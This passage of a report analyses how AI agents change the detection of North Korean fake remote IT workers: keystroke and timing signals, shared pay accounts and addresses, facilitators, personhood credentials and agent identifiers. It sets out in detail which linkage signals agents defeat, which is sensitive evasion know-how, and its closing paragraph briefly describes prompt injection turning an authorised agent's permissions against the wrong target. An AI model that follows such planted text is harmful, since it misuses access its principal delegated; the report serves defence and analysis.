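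In March 2026 Microsoft reported that these workers use AI to get hired, keep up with daily messages and maintain a consistent tone across emails and chat. People kept control of the objectives. Microsoft had not yet seen any hostile group use agents on a large scale, which it attributed to the agents' unreliability and the operational risks of using them.

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (29 October 2026) ranks North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI use, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). Jasper Sleet, Microsoft's name for the IT workers, is at the top stage, "operationalized", which means that AI is part of its whole workflow. Among other things, the group uses AI to keep several fake workers' stories consistent. But Microsoft judges that people still direct these operations and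 that none is fully autonomous.

Operators could change their methods quickly. IntelFusions reports that two other North Korean groups, which break into computer systems, began using an open-source hacking agent in late October 2026. Microsoft takes this as a sign that North Korea will adopt new AI tools as soon as they appear.

### What agents could take over

Current agents can take a written request, change code across a large project, run the tests and submit the result for review. The strongest often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that ordered its developers to double their output. With AI use at its April 2026 level, the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) per developer was about 1.8 times as high, but the number of *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, was only 1.4 times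 as high. AI-written changes received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to acceptance.

No published case describes a persona that AI agents ran alone from the job application to the last payday. This is only weak evidence that no such persona exists, because published cases cover only operators whom investigators found. Without such a case, researchers can only predict how fully automated personas would affect detection, though they can partly observe the effects of AI assistance.

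AI agents could let one operative hold more jobs, but meetings would still limit the number. Suppose, with invented figures, that each job needs two hours of meetings and six hours of programming a day. The busiest worker in the timesheets that Flare and IBM X-Force recovered worked 14 hours a day. An operative working those hours could manage one such job without AI. If AI made the programming 1.8 times as fast, each job would take about 5.3 hours and the operative could manage two. If agents did all the programming without supervision, only the meetings would remain, and the operative would have time for seven jobs. But if all the employers held their meetings in the same eight office hours, one person could attend for at most four personas, and only if no meetings clashed.

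The calculation overstates what the operator can do, because agents need instructions and checking. Even so, it suggests that people who can appear in meetings may become scarcer as programming gets cheaper.

### Hidden programmers already blur these signals

An operator can have one person get hired and another do the work without using an AI agent. ANY.RUN, the security company whose recording software Eldritch and García used, described such a scheme in an earlier investigation. A recruiter offered a real engineer 35 percent of the salary to attend interviews, daily meetings and occasional calls, while hidden "ghost developers" would log in to the engineer's laptop and do the job.

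If two personas have different ghost developers, their typing rhythms will differ and their sessions may overlap. An employer that relied on those signals would already miss the link between the personas, even without AI agents.

AI agents make timing signals more likely to link unrelated workers by mistake, because copies of the same agent behave alike. When freelancers do the work, the signals mainly miss true links between personas, because each freelancer has their own habits. Replacing a freelancer with an agent also removes a possible witness, who might have kept the operator's messages or talked to an investigator. The record of an agent's work is usually stored on the operator's own computer or with the AI provider.

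### Signal by signal

An agent may run on the employer's laptop under the persona's account, or it may run on the operator's own computer. If it runs on the operator's computer, a person or program has to transfer the finished work to the employer's systems. The table covers both arrangements.

| Signal | What it relied on | Agent works on the laptop | Agent works elsewhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
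| Typing delay | Distance between typist and laptop | Little remote typing to measure | Some delay remains, but pasted text gives few measurements | Weakens |
| Typing rhythm | One person's habits | No typing, or the product's own rhythm | Pasted text, or the product's own rhythm | Fails, and may create false matches |
| Working hours | A person's need for sleep | Work can continue all night | Finished work can arrive at any hour | Weakens; meeting times remain useful |
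| Lack of overlap | One person can type in one place at a time | Several agents can work at once | Several agents can work at once | Fails for typing; may survive for meetings |
| Shared pay account | Usable accounts are scarce | No direct change | No direct change | Holds, where operators still share accounts |
| Shared address or home network | Willing hosts are scarce | No direct change | No direct change | Holds while employers ship laptops |
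| Remote-control equipment | The operator is far from the laptop | Needed less often, but someone must give instructions | Still needed if work reaches the laptop remotely | Holds as a reason for suspicion |
| Legal identity | Records must belong to a real person | No direct change | No direct change | Holds, but rarely links personas |
| Live appearance | Someone must speak and be seen | AI can supply answers or alter the picture | AI can supply answers or alter the picture | Weakens on video, holds in person |
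| Writing and coding style | One author's habits | The AI model's style replaces much of them | The AI model's style replaces much of them | Mostly fails |
| Reused documents and photographs | Good originals cost effort | AI can make new ones for each persona | AI can make new ones for each persona | Weakens, but reused originals still link |

The verdicts about agents are inferences from how each signal works. Nobody has published a test of all the signals on personas that agents operate.

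### Why the timing signals weaken

*FP-Agent* (2026) compares the typing of people and of AI agents that operate a web browser, measuring the time between key presses and how long each key stays down. The averages for five agent products are far from the human figures, although some products hold keys down for closer to a human length of time.

| Typist | Average time between keys | Average time a key stays down |
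|---|---|---|
| People | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Claude | 0.56 ms | 0.94 ms |
| Manus | 1.39 ms | 53 ms |
| Browser Use | 5.31 ms | 10 ms |
| Skyvern | 9.52 ms | 11 ms |
| ChatGPT Agent | Not available | 67 ms |

Programs trained on this kind of behaviour identified the product almost perfectly. A match would therefore show that two workers use the same product, which thousands of honest people may also use. Coding agents often write directly to files, leaving no key presses to compare.

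Machine typing is not always this easy to recognise. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026), a study of devices that pose as keyboards, concludes that detection has to go beyond unusual speed and regularity, because software can vary both. A KVM-over-IP device also presents itself to the laptop as a keyboard, so the same limit applies. Keystroke timing can confirm that a person used the keyboard but not that the person composed the text, as Condrey (2026) points out in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*.

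Typing delay becomes a weaker signal because an agent running on a laptop in Arizona can act without the lag of an overseas connection. An operator abroad still sends instructions and approves steps, but much less often than someone who types all day. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst needs 500 responses to events on the screen to estimate the delay. A person who does all the work by hand might provide 1,000 a day, so the estimate would take half a day. A person who only approves an agent's steps might provide 50 a day, so it would take ten working days.

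Overlap in two accounts' activity becomes weaker evidence both for and against a shared operator. Previously, two accounts that regularly typed in the same minute were probably not the work of one person acting alone. Once one person can run several agents at the same time, overlapping activity is no longer a good reason to drop the suspicion. The agents also don't need to take turns, so their accounts need not show the lack of overlap that would have exposed the operator.

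Meetings may preserve part of the test, because a person speaking in one call can't easily speak in another. If two unrelated workers each spend ten half-hours a week in meetings, at random times within a 40-hour week, they would be in separate meetings at the same time for about 1.25 half-hours a week on average. In roughly one week in four they would have no clash, so an analyst would need many weeks of calendars. Recurring meetings add little, since a pair that does not clash this Monday will not clash next Monday. A cell with several callers would pass the test, as would two colleagues who attend the same meetings.

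### Do the scarce resources stay scarce?

According to Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025), facilitators in US criminal cases allegedly helped with recruitment, provided genuine identity documents and an address for the laptop, ran the laptop, installed remote-access software and logged in on the worker's behalf. An agent could take over some of the routine work on the laptop, but a person would still have to receive the laptop and supply the genuine identity documents.

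Some address signals can still be lost. Eldritch and García's three workers never needed a delivery address for equipment, because the start-up gave them virtual desktops. A company that gives its contractors virtual desktops removes the operator's need for a delivery address, one of the scarcest things an operator requires, and loses the chance to find two laptops in one house. But it gains a record of where each worker connects from, which may show that several workers share a server. The researchers found three rented servers that operatives used to reach the desktops. Such servers tend to stay in use for a long time, so one that investigators have already identified can help expose a later worker.

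The three developers' pay accounts did not link them either. One was at Lead Bank in Kansas City, one at Citibank in New York and one with the payment service Wise. The clearest link was that a recruiter introduced the first developer, who recommended the second, who recommended the third. Referrals do not depend on typing, so they would still link the identities if agents did the work, though honest employees recommend friends too.

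AI may also make accounts and identities less scarce. The first developer, Angelo, claimed to live in Texas but sent a Californian driving licence. Its file data showed that someone had processed the image with Google's Gemini, and it carried SynthID, a hidden mark that Google adds to AI-made images. Better forgeries may pass more checks, which could let an operator open a separate account for every persona. But a request for photo identification was still an obstacle for another applicant, who said he could not provide any for at least a month, until his first salary arrived.

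Live video is the weakest of the supposedly durable signals, because voice-changing and face-swapping software can disguise a person who appears under two names. But the AI tools that operators rely on in meetings can fail. In a daily meeting at the fake start-up, one worker panicked as his turn to speak approached, probably because his translation software had stopped, and seems to have faked a cough to avoid speaking. This exposed his dependence on the software but did not link him to another persona. Meeting in person is much harder to fake, though a facilitator can still appear in the operator's place.

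Cheaper programming could make personas easier to link through resources that remain scarce, such as people willing to host laptops in their homes. A hypothetical operator with 20 hosts and enough programmers for 20 personas could put one laptop in each home, so no two personas would share an address. If agents let the operator run 60 personas with the same 20 hosts, each home would hold three laptops, and 60 of the 1,770 possible pairs of personas (about 3.4 percent) would share an address.

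That prediction holds only if finding hosts is harder than finding jobs. The FBI reports that operators are recruiting more facilitators and putting fewer laptops in each farm, which suggests otherwise. Greater demand could also raise pay for hosts and draw more people into hosting. Tracking what facilitators are paid may therefore be useful. If agents do most of the work and operators still pay 35 percent of a salary to someone who lends their face, then the operation is limited by the supply of people willing to lend their faces and homes.

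### Honest staff use agents too

The likelihood ratio for a shared trait depends on how common the trait is among honest workers as well as among an operator's personas. Suppose, with invented rates, that 90 in 100 personas show machine-speed typing and 1 in 100 honest workers do. Both identities would show it in 81 percent of pairs run by one operator and 0.01 percent of pairs of honest workers, a ratio of 8,100. If half of the honest workers start using the same kind of agent, the ratio falls to about 3.2, even though the operator's behavior hasn't changed. An employer that keeps using the old ratio would falsely accuse many honest workers who use agents it gave them.

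CrowdStrike (2026) reports that activity by AI agents now produces 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity does, making malicious behaviour harder to distinguish from expected AI behaviour. The figure covers threats in general and does not measure how many leads are false alarms, but it implies that evidence of automation is becoming a poor reason to investigate an employee.

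Rising output is similarly ambiguous, since a worker who delivers twice as much as a year ago may have a hidden team or may be following a company instruction to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows one company where the share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically.

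Fewer human reviews could remove one way that employers notice false workers. Weaver lost his job because colleagues saw that his work was weak. If a persona's agent writes acceptable code and another AI reviews most of it, colleagues have fewer chances to ask awkward questions. Reverts did not become a larger share of the company's changes, so its code may have been no worse, but less contact between people can make it harder to tell who is doing the work.

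### The linkage example without timing

The invented company from the previous calculation has 10,000 remote workers, and one operator controls five of them. Two workers with long typing delays, similar hours and the same pay account had a 99 percent chance of both being controlled by that operator. Now suppose agents make typing delay and hours uninformative, so that each has a likelihood ratio of 1.

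The starting odds are still about 0.0000002, and a shared pay account still has a ratio of 30,000. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.006, or a probability of about 0.6 percent, so a shared account alone can no longer overcome the low base rate.

A shared address could appear to supply the missing evidence. Among innocent pairs, 200 of about 50 million share one, or 4 in a million. If the operator spreads its laptops so that only 8 in 100 of its pairs share an address, its pairs are still 20,000 times as likely to share one as innocent pairs are. Treating the address and the account as independent evidence, the odds that one operator is behind both identities rise from 0.006 to 0.006 × 20,000 = 120, a probability of about 99 percent.

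A shared account and a shared house are not independent signals, because the 90 couples from the earlier calculation show both. The operator is expected to have only 0.6 pairs with a shared account. Even if the same facilitator always supplied both the account and the house, the probability that a pair showing both signals belongs to the operator would be only about 0.7 percent (0.6 divided by 90.6).

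| Evidence, with timing ratios at 1 | Probability of a shared operator |
|---|---|
| Shared pay account | 0.6% |
| Shared account and address, treated as independent | 99% |
| Shared account and address, counting the couples | At most 0.7% |
| The same, after benefits records explain 84 of the 90 couples | At most 9% |
| Shared pay account with a confirmed persona | 92% |

Removing known couples helps, but most of the remaining pairs are still innocent. Starting from a confirmed case still works because it never depended on typing, so the last row is the same as in the earlier example.

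Finding the first confirmed case becomes harder, however. In the earlier example, the company could find its first personas by reviewing everyone with a long delay. If agents remove the delay, the company would have to rely on an identity check, a tip, a bank or an investigator instead. Timing signals may therefore be more useful for starting an investigation than for linking the suspects afterwards.

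### Links that agents may create

Agents could also leave traces of their own. The most obvious trace, the AI model's behaviour, is probably the least useful for linking identities. Microsoft took chatty comments and emojis marking success and failure as signs of AI assistance in malicious code from another North Korean group, but many honest programmers' files contain them too. In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), one AI model imitated five different hacking groups, and the agents converged on some of the same methods, so a shared quirk may identify the model and not the operator.

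Instructions are more promising, because an operator writes or chooses them. The cell that McKenzie joined generated its personas' work histories from one fixed prompt, whose rules included "No U.S. companies". A history without American employers is hard for a North American company to check, but it also creates a pattern that can be seen by comparing the cell's résumés.

The strength of this pattern as evidence depends on which applicants are being compared. Suppose, using invented rates, that 90% of the cell's personas have no American employer, compared with 5% of honest applicants for the same jobs. Two of the cell's personas would then be 324 times as likely as two honest applicants to share the pattern (0.81 divided by 0.0025). If the employer is comparing applicants already under suspicion, and 60% of other operators' personas follow the same practice, the ratio falls to about 2.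 Like a popular VPN, a rule that many cells copy would help identify false applicants but do little to group them by operator. Many honest immigrants also have no American employer on their résumés, so a filter based on this rule alone would risk unlawful discrimination.

A longer or stranger instruction would be better evidence. Coding agents can read a file of standing instructions before each task. Anthropic describes a separate case in which an extortionist kept a file of preferred methods and a cover story for Claude to read. If two personas saved files with the same wording into two employers' projects, that would link them strongly, unless someone had published the text. Teams share useful instruction files online, so an investigator would have to search for the wording first. No published case links IT worker personas this way.

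If an AI provider has a public outage, an operator's personas might all stop work, but so would many honest users. If 90 in 100 linked pairs stopped, compared with 80 in 100 unrelated pairs, the ratio would be 1.1, which is almost no evidence of a link. A provider closing one operator's account would affect only the personas that depend on it. If both members of a linked pair then stopped in the same hour in 50 of 100 cases, and unrelated pairs did so in 1 of 100, the ratio would be 50. An employer would usually not know that an account had closed, and a careful operator could keep a spare, so this evidence is more likely to support an existing suspicion than to start one.

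Files made in batches may be more informative. IntelFusions reports that Microsoft found more than 100 fraudulent documents from a North Korean hacking group, and their metadata showed that dozens were created within minutes of each other. Microsoft considered an AI platform the likely source. Two résumés created in the same minute with the same unusual software settings could link their applicants, much as the two Chinese passports photographed eight minutes apart did. However, recruitment websites often convert uploaded files and replace their dates, so matching times might only show when the website processed the files.

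The most direct link between identities in the published record that relies on AI-generated material comes from a reused portrait. Microsoft shows two résumés with different names and recognisably the same AI-generated portrait against different backgrounds. The reuse makes this match strong, but the operator could have avoided it by generating another portrait. The Gemini mark on the false driving licence was good evidence that the document was not genuine, but it did not connect its owner to the other two developers.

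Accounts are harder to replace for each persona. On his first day at the fake start-up, Angelo signed in to his personal Google account and synchronised it with the company's desktop. This copied over his browsing history, saved passwords and browser extensions, including tools for storing prompts, filling in job applications and answering interview questions. If an operator used the same personal AI account on two employers' machines, the account identifier could link the personas regardless of who or what wrote the code. Each employer can see such sign-ins on its own equipment, but would normally have no access to the other's records.

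## Tying each job to one verified person

AI agents let an operator add personas easily, but they do not supply more people. An employer can take advantage of this by requiring a different, verified person behind each job. Ordinary identity proofing is not enough, because it does not show whether the same person is already behind another job.

### Why one party can pose as many

In computer security, a *Sybil attack* is one party's use of many false identities. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large system cannot realistically prevent such attacks unless a trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party. In his model, a computer has contact with others only through the messages they send over a network, much as a company may with a remote worker. Without an authority, the computer can confirm that two identities belong to different parties only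 by setting a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one.

Douceur proved four limits on this kind of testing:

- **Unequal resources.** A party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest to pass.
- **Tests at different times.** If the tests happen one after another, a single party can pass as any number of participants by reusing the same resources.
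- **Vouching.** If newcomers get in on the word of, say, five accepted identities, an attacker who controls five can admit as many more as it likes.
- **Uncoordinated testers.** If 100 participants test newcomers at different times and five of them are enough to vouch for someone, one weak attacker can get 20 identities accepted, one from each group of five.

Remote hiring has all four weaknesses. Companies interview candidates one at a time, so one person can interview as any number of personas. Personas recommend one another, and employers do not coordinate their checks.

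Douceur thought it unrealistic to assume that computers have nearly equal resources. Physical presence is more evenly distributed, since nobody can be in two rooms at once. But an operator can send its own staff or hire other people to appear, so a cell of nine can pass as nine separate workers in any test of presence.

### Checks an employer can run

The cheapest check is a live video call in which the worker holds up an identity document. In 2025 the FBI suggested asking the worker to point the camera out of a window and answer questions about the location, or to wave a hand in front of their face, which may disrupt AI-generated video. It also advised companies to keep images from the call and compare them with the person who appears in later meetings, in case one person passes the interview and another does the job. These tests may already be losing their value. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues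 warned in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that AI avatars could increasingly mimic the poses that video checks require.

An operator can also replace the camera feed with false video, as the capture card in the Huntress case made possible. *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, from the US standards agency NIST, requires organisations that check identities by video to guard against this. These safeguards don't stop a facilitator who shows a genuine document and their own face.

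In-person identity proofing replaces video with a trained staff member who examines the document and compares it with the person in the room. The highest of the three assurance levels in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) requires an attended session on site. NIST also recommends training staff to spot signs of coercion and sending a notice to an address the organisation has confirmed separately. Such a notice could reach a victim of identity theft, much as a start-up's welcome package reached the man in Texas.

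A facilitator who lends their own name can attend in-person proofing, and the FBI says some already submit fingerprints for operators. In-person proofing is therefore strong evidence that an identity is neither invented nor stolen, but weak evidence of who will do the work. It limits the number of personas only if someone compares faces or fingerprints across sessions. Otherwise, one facilitator with five forged licences could attend five sessions at five companies.

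An employer can hand over the laptop during the same session. Chapman received laptops for dozens of identities because delivery companies do not check whether the recipient is the employee. She could not have collected those laptops in person under 68 names. A facilitator with one persona could still collect one laptop, take it home and attach a KVM-over-IP device.

A *hardware key* is a small device that stores a secret code and uses it to approve a login when someone touches it. The employer can also require the login to use a security chip inside the laptop. A successful login then shows that the right key and laptop were present and that somebody touched the key. This would stop an operator from signing in to company email on a computer abroad. In the case Microsoft's investigators described, one phone approved logins for several accounts, and hardware keys would replace those approvals.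 But a facilitator who already switches on the laptop each morning can also touch the key.

Separate keys are also poor evidence that two workers are different people, because one person can own several. Adler and colleagues make the same point about phone numbers and email addresses. Douceur noted that a system based on keys built into hardware relies on the manufacturer as its trusted authority. The manufacturer can vouch for the device but does not know who holds it.

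The employer repeats the face match at random moments, or before a sensitive step such as exporting customer records. A match shows that the enrolled person was available at that moment. The facilitator therefore has to stay near the laptop during working hours, which makes the arrangement more expensive and harder to combine with another job.

Repeat checks are better at linking personas when they happen at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that five employers each check one persona once a day, at a random time in the same eight hours, and each check takes five minutes. One caller using face-swapping software could answer all five without overlap on about 81 percent of days. If all five personas worked for one company that checked everyone at the same time, the caller could answer only one. Douceur makes this point about simultaneous tests, and a single employer can apply it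 without outside help.

A missed or failed check proves little, because honest people take breaks and face-matching software makes mistakes. If the software wrongly rejected one honest attempt in 200, the invented company with 10,000 remote workers would have about 50 false rejections a day. A second attempt or a call from a manager could resolve most of them.

| Measure | Main cost to the employer | Who bears the burden |
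|---|---|---|
| Live document check | Staff time and software that detects false video | People with slow connections, blind staff who struggle to line up a camera, anyone who no longer resembles their photograph |
| In-person proofing | Trained staff and sites, or workers' travel | Disabled staff who cannot easily travel, rural staff, staff in countries without a site |
| Laptop collection in person | A collection point, and another visit for each replacement | The same groups, unless collection and proofing share one visit |
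| Hardware key | One device per worker, spares and a way to replace lost keys | Staff with limited use of their hands, staff abroad who wait for replacements |
| Repeat checks | Software, interruptions and reviews of failed matches | Carers, people who need medical breaks, people with facial differences |

US disability law generally requires employers to offer reasonable alternatives to workers whose disability prevents them from completing the usual identity check. Operators can request exceptions too, so sending a proofing agent to the worker's home is safer than waiving the check.

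When personas are rare, checking everyone in person is expensive for each persona stopped. If a visit hypothetically costs $200, the company would spend $2 million to check its 10,000 workers and perhaps stop five personas, or $400,000 per persona. Visiting only the 500 people in roles with sensitive access would cost $100,000 but miss personas in other roles.

### Personhood credentials

A *personhood credential* is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, without revealing the person's identity. Adler and colleagues require that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace or connect the holder's use of it across services, even if the services and the issuer work together.

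The holder first enrols with an issuer, which could be a government agency. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person and has not enrolled before, perhaps using a tax number or passport. The holder's phone then stores the credential. When a service asks for proof, the phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows the holder has a valid credential without revealing it. The phone can also create a different pseudonym for each service, which stays the same each time the holder uses that service.

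Suppose the insurer that hired Weaver sees the pseudonym A17. If the same credential holder applies again under another persona, the insurer sees A17 again and knows that both applications came from one person. A bank that hires the holder sees a different pseudonym, Q52, and cannot link it to A17.

An employer could therefore detect a credential used twice within its own workforce, but not one also used at another company. Company C, which employed three personas at once, would have required three credentials from three people. Five employers with one persona each would have seen five unrelated pseudonyms, even if all five came from the same person's credential. Employers could detect reuse across companies by acting as a single service with a shared hiring register. But the register would also reveal every honest person with two jobs, which is the kind of tracking that personhood credentials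 exist to prevent.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that no single institution controls who counts as a person. But if an employer accepted credentials from three issuers, the same person could appear under three pseudonyms. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes websites that admit only visitors whom a person vouches for. The limit on one person's identities at such a site is the sum of the limits set by all the issuers the site accepts.

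Employers also need a worker's legal name for tax and payroll, so a credential that hides the name could accompany identity proofing but cannot replace it. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) allows for credentials that also carry confirmed details such as age or membership of an institution.

### The case for credentials and the objections

Adler and colleagues base their case on the fact that AI systems cannot appear in person as human beings or break modern cryptography. An operator can generate any number of portraits and résumés but not credentials, so each extra persona requires another enrolled person. They also argue that without such credentials, institutions may demand identity documents everywhere and end up with a record of people's whole online lives.

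They acknowledge difficulties, including the exclusion of people who can't get a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and an estimated 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees and people who change country or name may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. If a job requires one, someone can lose their income because of a problem at the issuer.

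Issuers could also refuse credentials to particular groups, and a hostile government could withhold them from dissidents. Porcelli's design hides from the state which websites a person visits, but a state that runs the issuer would still know who had obtained proofs and could stop someone from getting new ones.

Holders can still lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues call for credentials to expire or for holders to prove themselves again regularly, and expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service doesn't limit how often someone can use a credential. Limiting each credential to one job would make each rental less useful, but the operator could rent a separate credential for each persona.

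### Early deployments

World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is the most prominent attempt to count each person only once. Its Orb, a ball-sized camera, photographs a person's face and irises and issues a World ID if the irises are new to the system. By April 2026, the company counted more than 18 million people verified by Orb, according to UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?*. World ID also offers weaker checks based on a selfie or a government document, and each company using World ID chooses which check to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Only the Orb check compares irises, so an employer that accepted selfies would have much weaker evidence that two workers were different people.

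World began selling the system to employers in October 2026. According to Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, World ID for Zoom compares the Orb photograph, a new selfie and the meeting video, and shows a badge beside the participant if all three match. World offers to place Orbs in clients' offices, and its first partners include Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Bain Capital's crypto arm and Pantera have also bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is weaker evidence of demand than an unconnected employer's would be.

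One check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. A longer period is more convenient but makes the badge weaker evidence of who is using the account. A facilitator with a genuine World ID could also earn the badge, attend the meetings and leave the work to an operator. Like other credentials of this type, World ID can produce a code that is unique to one holder in one context, which would let a company check whether the same holder is behind two accounts.

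Lending a credential would become harder if each use required a fresh face match tied to the credential. *BioBind* (2026) describes World's draft specifications for this. A protected computer in the cloud compares the faces and signs the result, and the holder's proof ties that result to the credential and the specific request. The protected computer sees the raw face images, so the holder must trust it with them. A willing facilitator could still supply the face each time.

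Regulators have objected to how World collects biometric data. Torpey reports that in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete such data because it had obtained consent by offering cryptocurrency. The Philippines' privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order that October on similar grounds. Critics quoted by The Next Web (2026) argue that recruitment has disproportionately targeted lower-income communities. World replies that it encrypts iris images and keeps them only on the user's phone. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* lists bans or enforcement action in seven jurisdictions, including Germany, Brazil and South Korea. An international employer therefore could not rely on the Orb for all its staff.

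The European Union, by contrast, requires its member states to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026. The wallet will hold state-issued identity data that is unique to each person within a country. According to a European Commission paper cited by Porcelli, having this data would be enough to show that a user is human if repeat use were limited. Today's wallets do not enforce such a limit. A user can hold several pseudonyms with the same organisation, or delete one and obtain another, and one device can hold more than one wallet.

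An employer that asks the wallet for the worker's legal identity avoids this problem, because it would easily notice two personas with the same identity data. The employer would first have to register as an organisation that relies on the wallets, under rules that apply from 24 December 2026. The system excludes people from outside the EU who have no wallet, and anyone without a suitable phone.

### Renting a real person

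Idena, a cryptocurrency network that gave each verified person one vote and equal rewards, is the best-documented test of whether people rent out proof of personhood. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Every one to three weeks, all participants had the same two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. The puzzles kept out bots, and testing everyone at once, as Douceur's result requires, meant that one person could rarely maintain more than one account.

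The designers had also tried to prevent account sales. The system locked 20 percent of each account's rewards. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw them, but doing so destroyed the account. A buyer always risked the seller doing this after the sale.

Many participants rented out their accounts instead. They solved the puzzles on schedule while a "puppeteer" held the key, controlled the account and at best paid them a share of the rewards, which were worth only $2 to $14 for about half an hour's effort. The puzzles verified that each account had a different person behind it, but not who controlled it. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 percent of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19 percent.

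The study is detailed, though two of its three authors held Idena's currency and one had founded the network. Its prices probably do not apply to employment, because someone who lends a legal identity for a job may face tax demands and prison, while an Idena participant risked little. The 35 percent of a salary that a recruiter offered in ANY.RUN's investigation is a better guide to what it costs to get someone to lend their identity for a job.

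Operators can now look for such people on an open marketplace. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman.ai, which launched in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for tasks. They collected all 303 job offers visible on 20 February and found that software had posted at least 99 of them through the site's programming interfaces. One account, apparently an agent, asked for someone to meet a man with a cold drink at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30.

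Two coders independently sorted the offers by type of abuse and identified four for someone to assume another person's professional identity. In the most explicit, the poster wanted a native English speaker to represent a supplied profile in every interview and in daily team communications, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". The pay was $60 an hour for an estimated 30 hours, or $1,800. A related offer from the same poster received 72 applications.

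These offers are good evidence that some people want to rent a stand-in and that many others will at least apply, but they don't show that a rental took place. The marketplace filled under 1 percent of its places, and 35 of the 37 offers marked as completed had no recorded worker. Someone posted the explicit offer through the ordinary website, so it does not show an AI agent recruiting a facilitator. Agents already post other tasks there, though, so the recruiting may become easier to automate.

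### The cost of one facilitator per persona

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging these services by what an attacker pays for each identity after the first. For an employer, the equivalent is what an operator pays for another facilitator.

The figures in this example are invented. Each job lasts six months and pays $48,000. Paying someone to do the work costs $12,000. A facilitator takes 35 percent of one job's pay, or $16,800, and costs $3,000 to find. For that price, one facilitator can serve five jobs under loose checks but only one under strict checks.

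| Arrangement | Facilitators for 5 jobs | Profit from 5 jobs | Facilitators for 50 jobs | Profit from 50 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One facilitator for every five jobs | 1 | $160,200 | 10 | $1,602,000 |
| One facilitator per job | 5 | $81,000 | 50 | $810,000 |
| One per job, who takes half the pay | 5 | $45,000 | 50 | $450,000 |
| One per job at 35 percent, with AI agents doing the work for free | 5 | $141,000 | 50 | $1,410,000 |

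Strict checks roughly halve the profit in both cases but do not remove it. The operator would lose money only if facilitators took more than about 69 percent of the pay. If agents did the work for free, that limit would rise to about 94 percent, so cheaper work would leave the operator more to spend on facilitators.

More facilitators also mean more possible witnesses. If each facilitator had a 2 percent chance each month of talking to the police or an employer, the chance that at least one would do so within six months would be 11 percent with one facilitator, 45 percent with five and 99.8 percent with 50. But, as with smaller laptop farms, each witness would expose fewer personas.

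The supply of facilitators could restrict a large operator far more than their price. Suppose an operator can find two new facilitators a month and each leaves after one six-month job. It can then have at most 12 working at once. This limit would not affect an operator with five jobs, but one with 50 would have to drop to 12, and its profit over six months would fall 88 percent, from $1,602,000 to about $194,000. If a marketplace helped it find nine facilitators a month, it could fill all 50 jobs.

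## Tracing AI agents to the people answerable for them

A worker whose identity is genuine can still hand the job to someone else or to a machine. Other measures are designed to identify who is behind each AI agent, on the assumption that agents will do much of the work. The main tool is the *agent identifier*, a verifiable label that ties an agent's actions to the person or firm answerable for it.

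### How an agent identifier works

Suppose Dana Reed, a fictitious and honest colleague of Paul Weaver, wants an agent to repair the insurer's online claims form. The insurer could arrange this in four steps.

1. **The agent gets its own credential.** The insurer registers the agent and gives it a digital key, separate from Dana's password. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends identities that last only a short time, because agents themselves are often short-lived.
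2. **Dana delegates authority.** She signs in and allows the agent to read one codebase and propose changes to it until 5 p.m. The insurer's login system then issues a *token*, a signed digital pass that names both Dana and the agent. In the design set out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), such a pass works for one agent only, expires by itself, and can be revoked early if the agent misbehaves.
3. **Each system checks the pass.** The code server confirms that the signature is genuine, that the pass covers the requested action and that the agent holds the matching key. Without the key check, anyone who stole the pass could use it, a weakness that NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) finds in many early agent projects.
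4. **The log records both names.** An entry reads "agent 41, for Dana Reed". If the agent had used Dana's password, the entry would contain only her name, and nobody could tell later which changes she had made herself.

An agent may start other agents to do parts of the job, and each of those needs a pass too, preferably with narrower permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, lists these chains of agents among the unsolved problems because there is no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at each link.

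The log identifies who is answerable for an action, but that person may not have intended it. An attacker can plant text in a document that tricks an agent with a valid pass into using its permissions on the wrong target. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, says current login standards do not prevent this. The log entry would still name Dana. Her approval may also mean little if the agent asks for permission all day, since people who see constant requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

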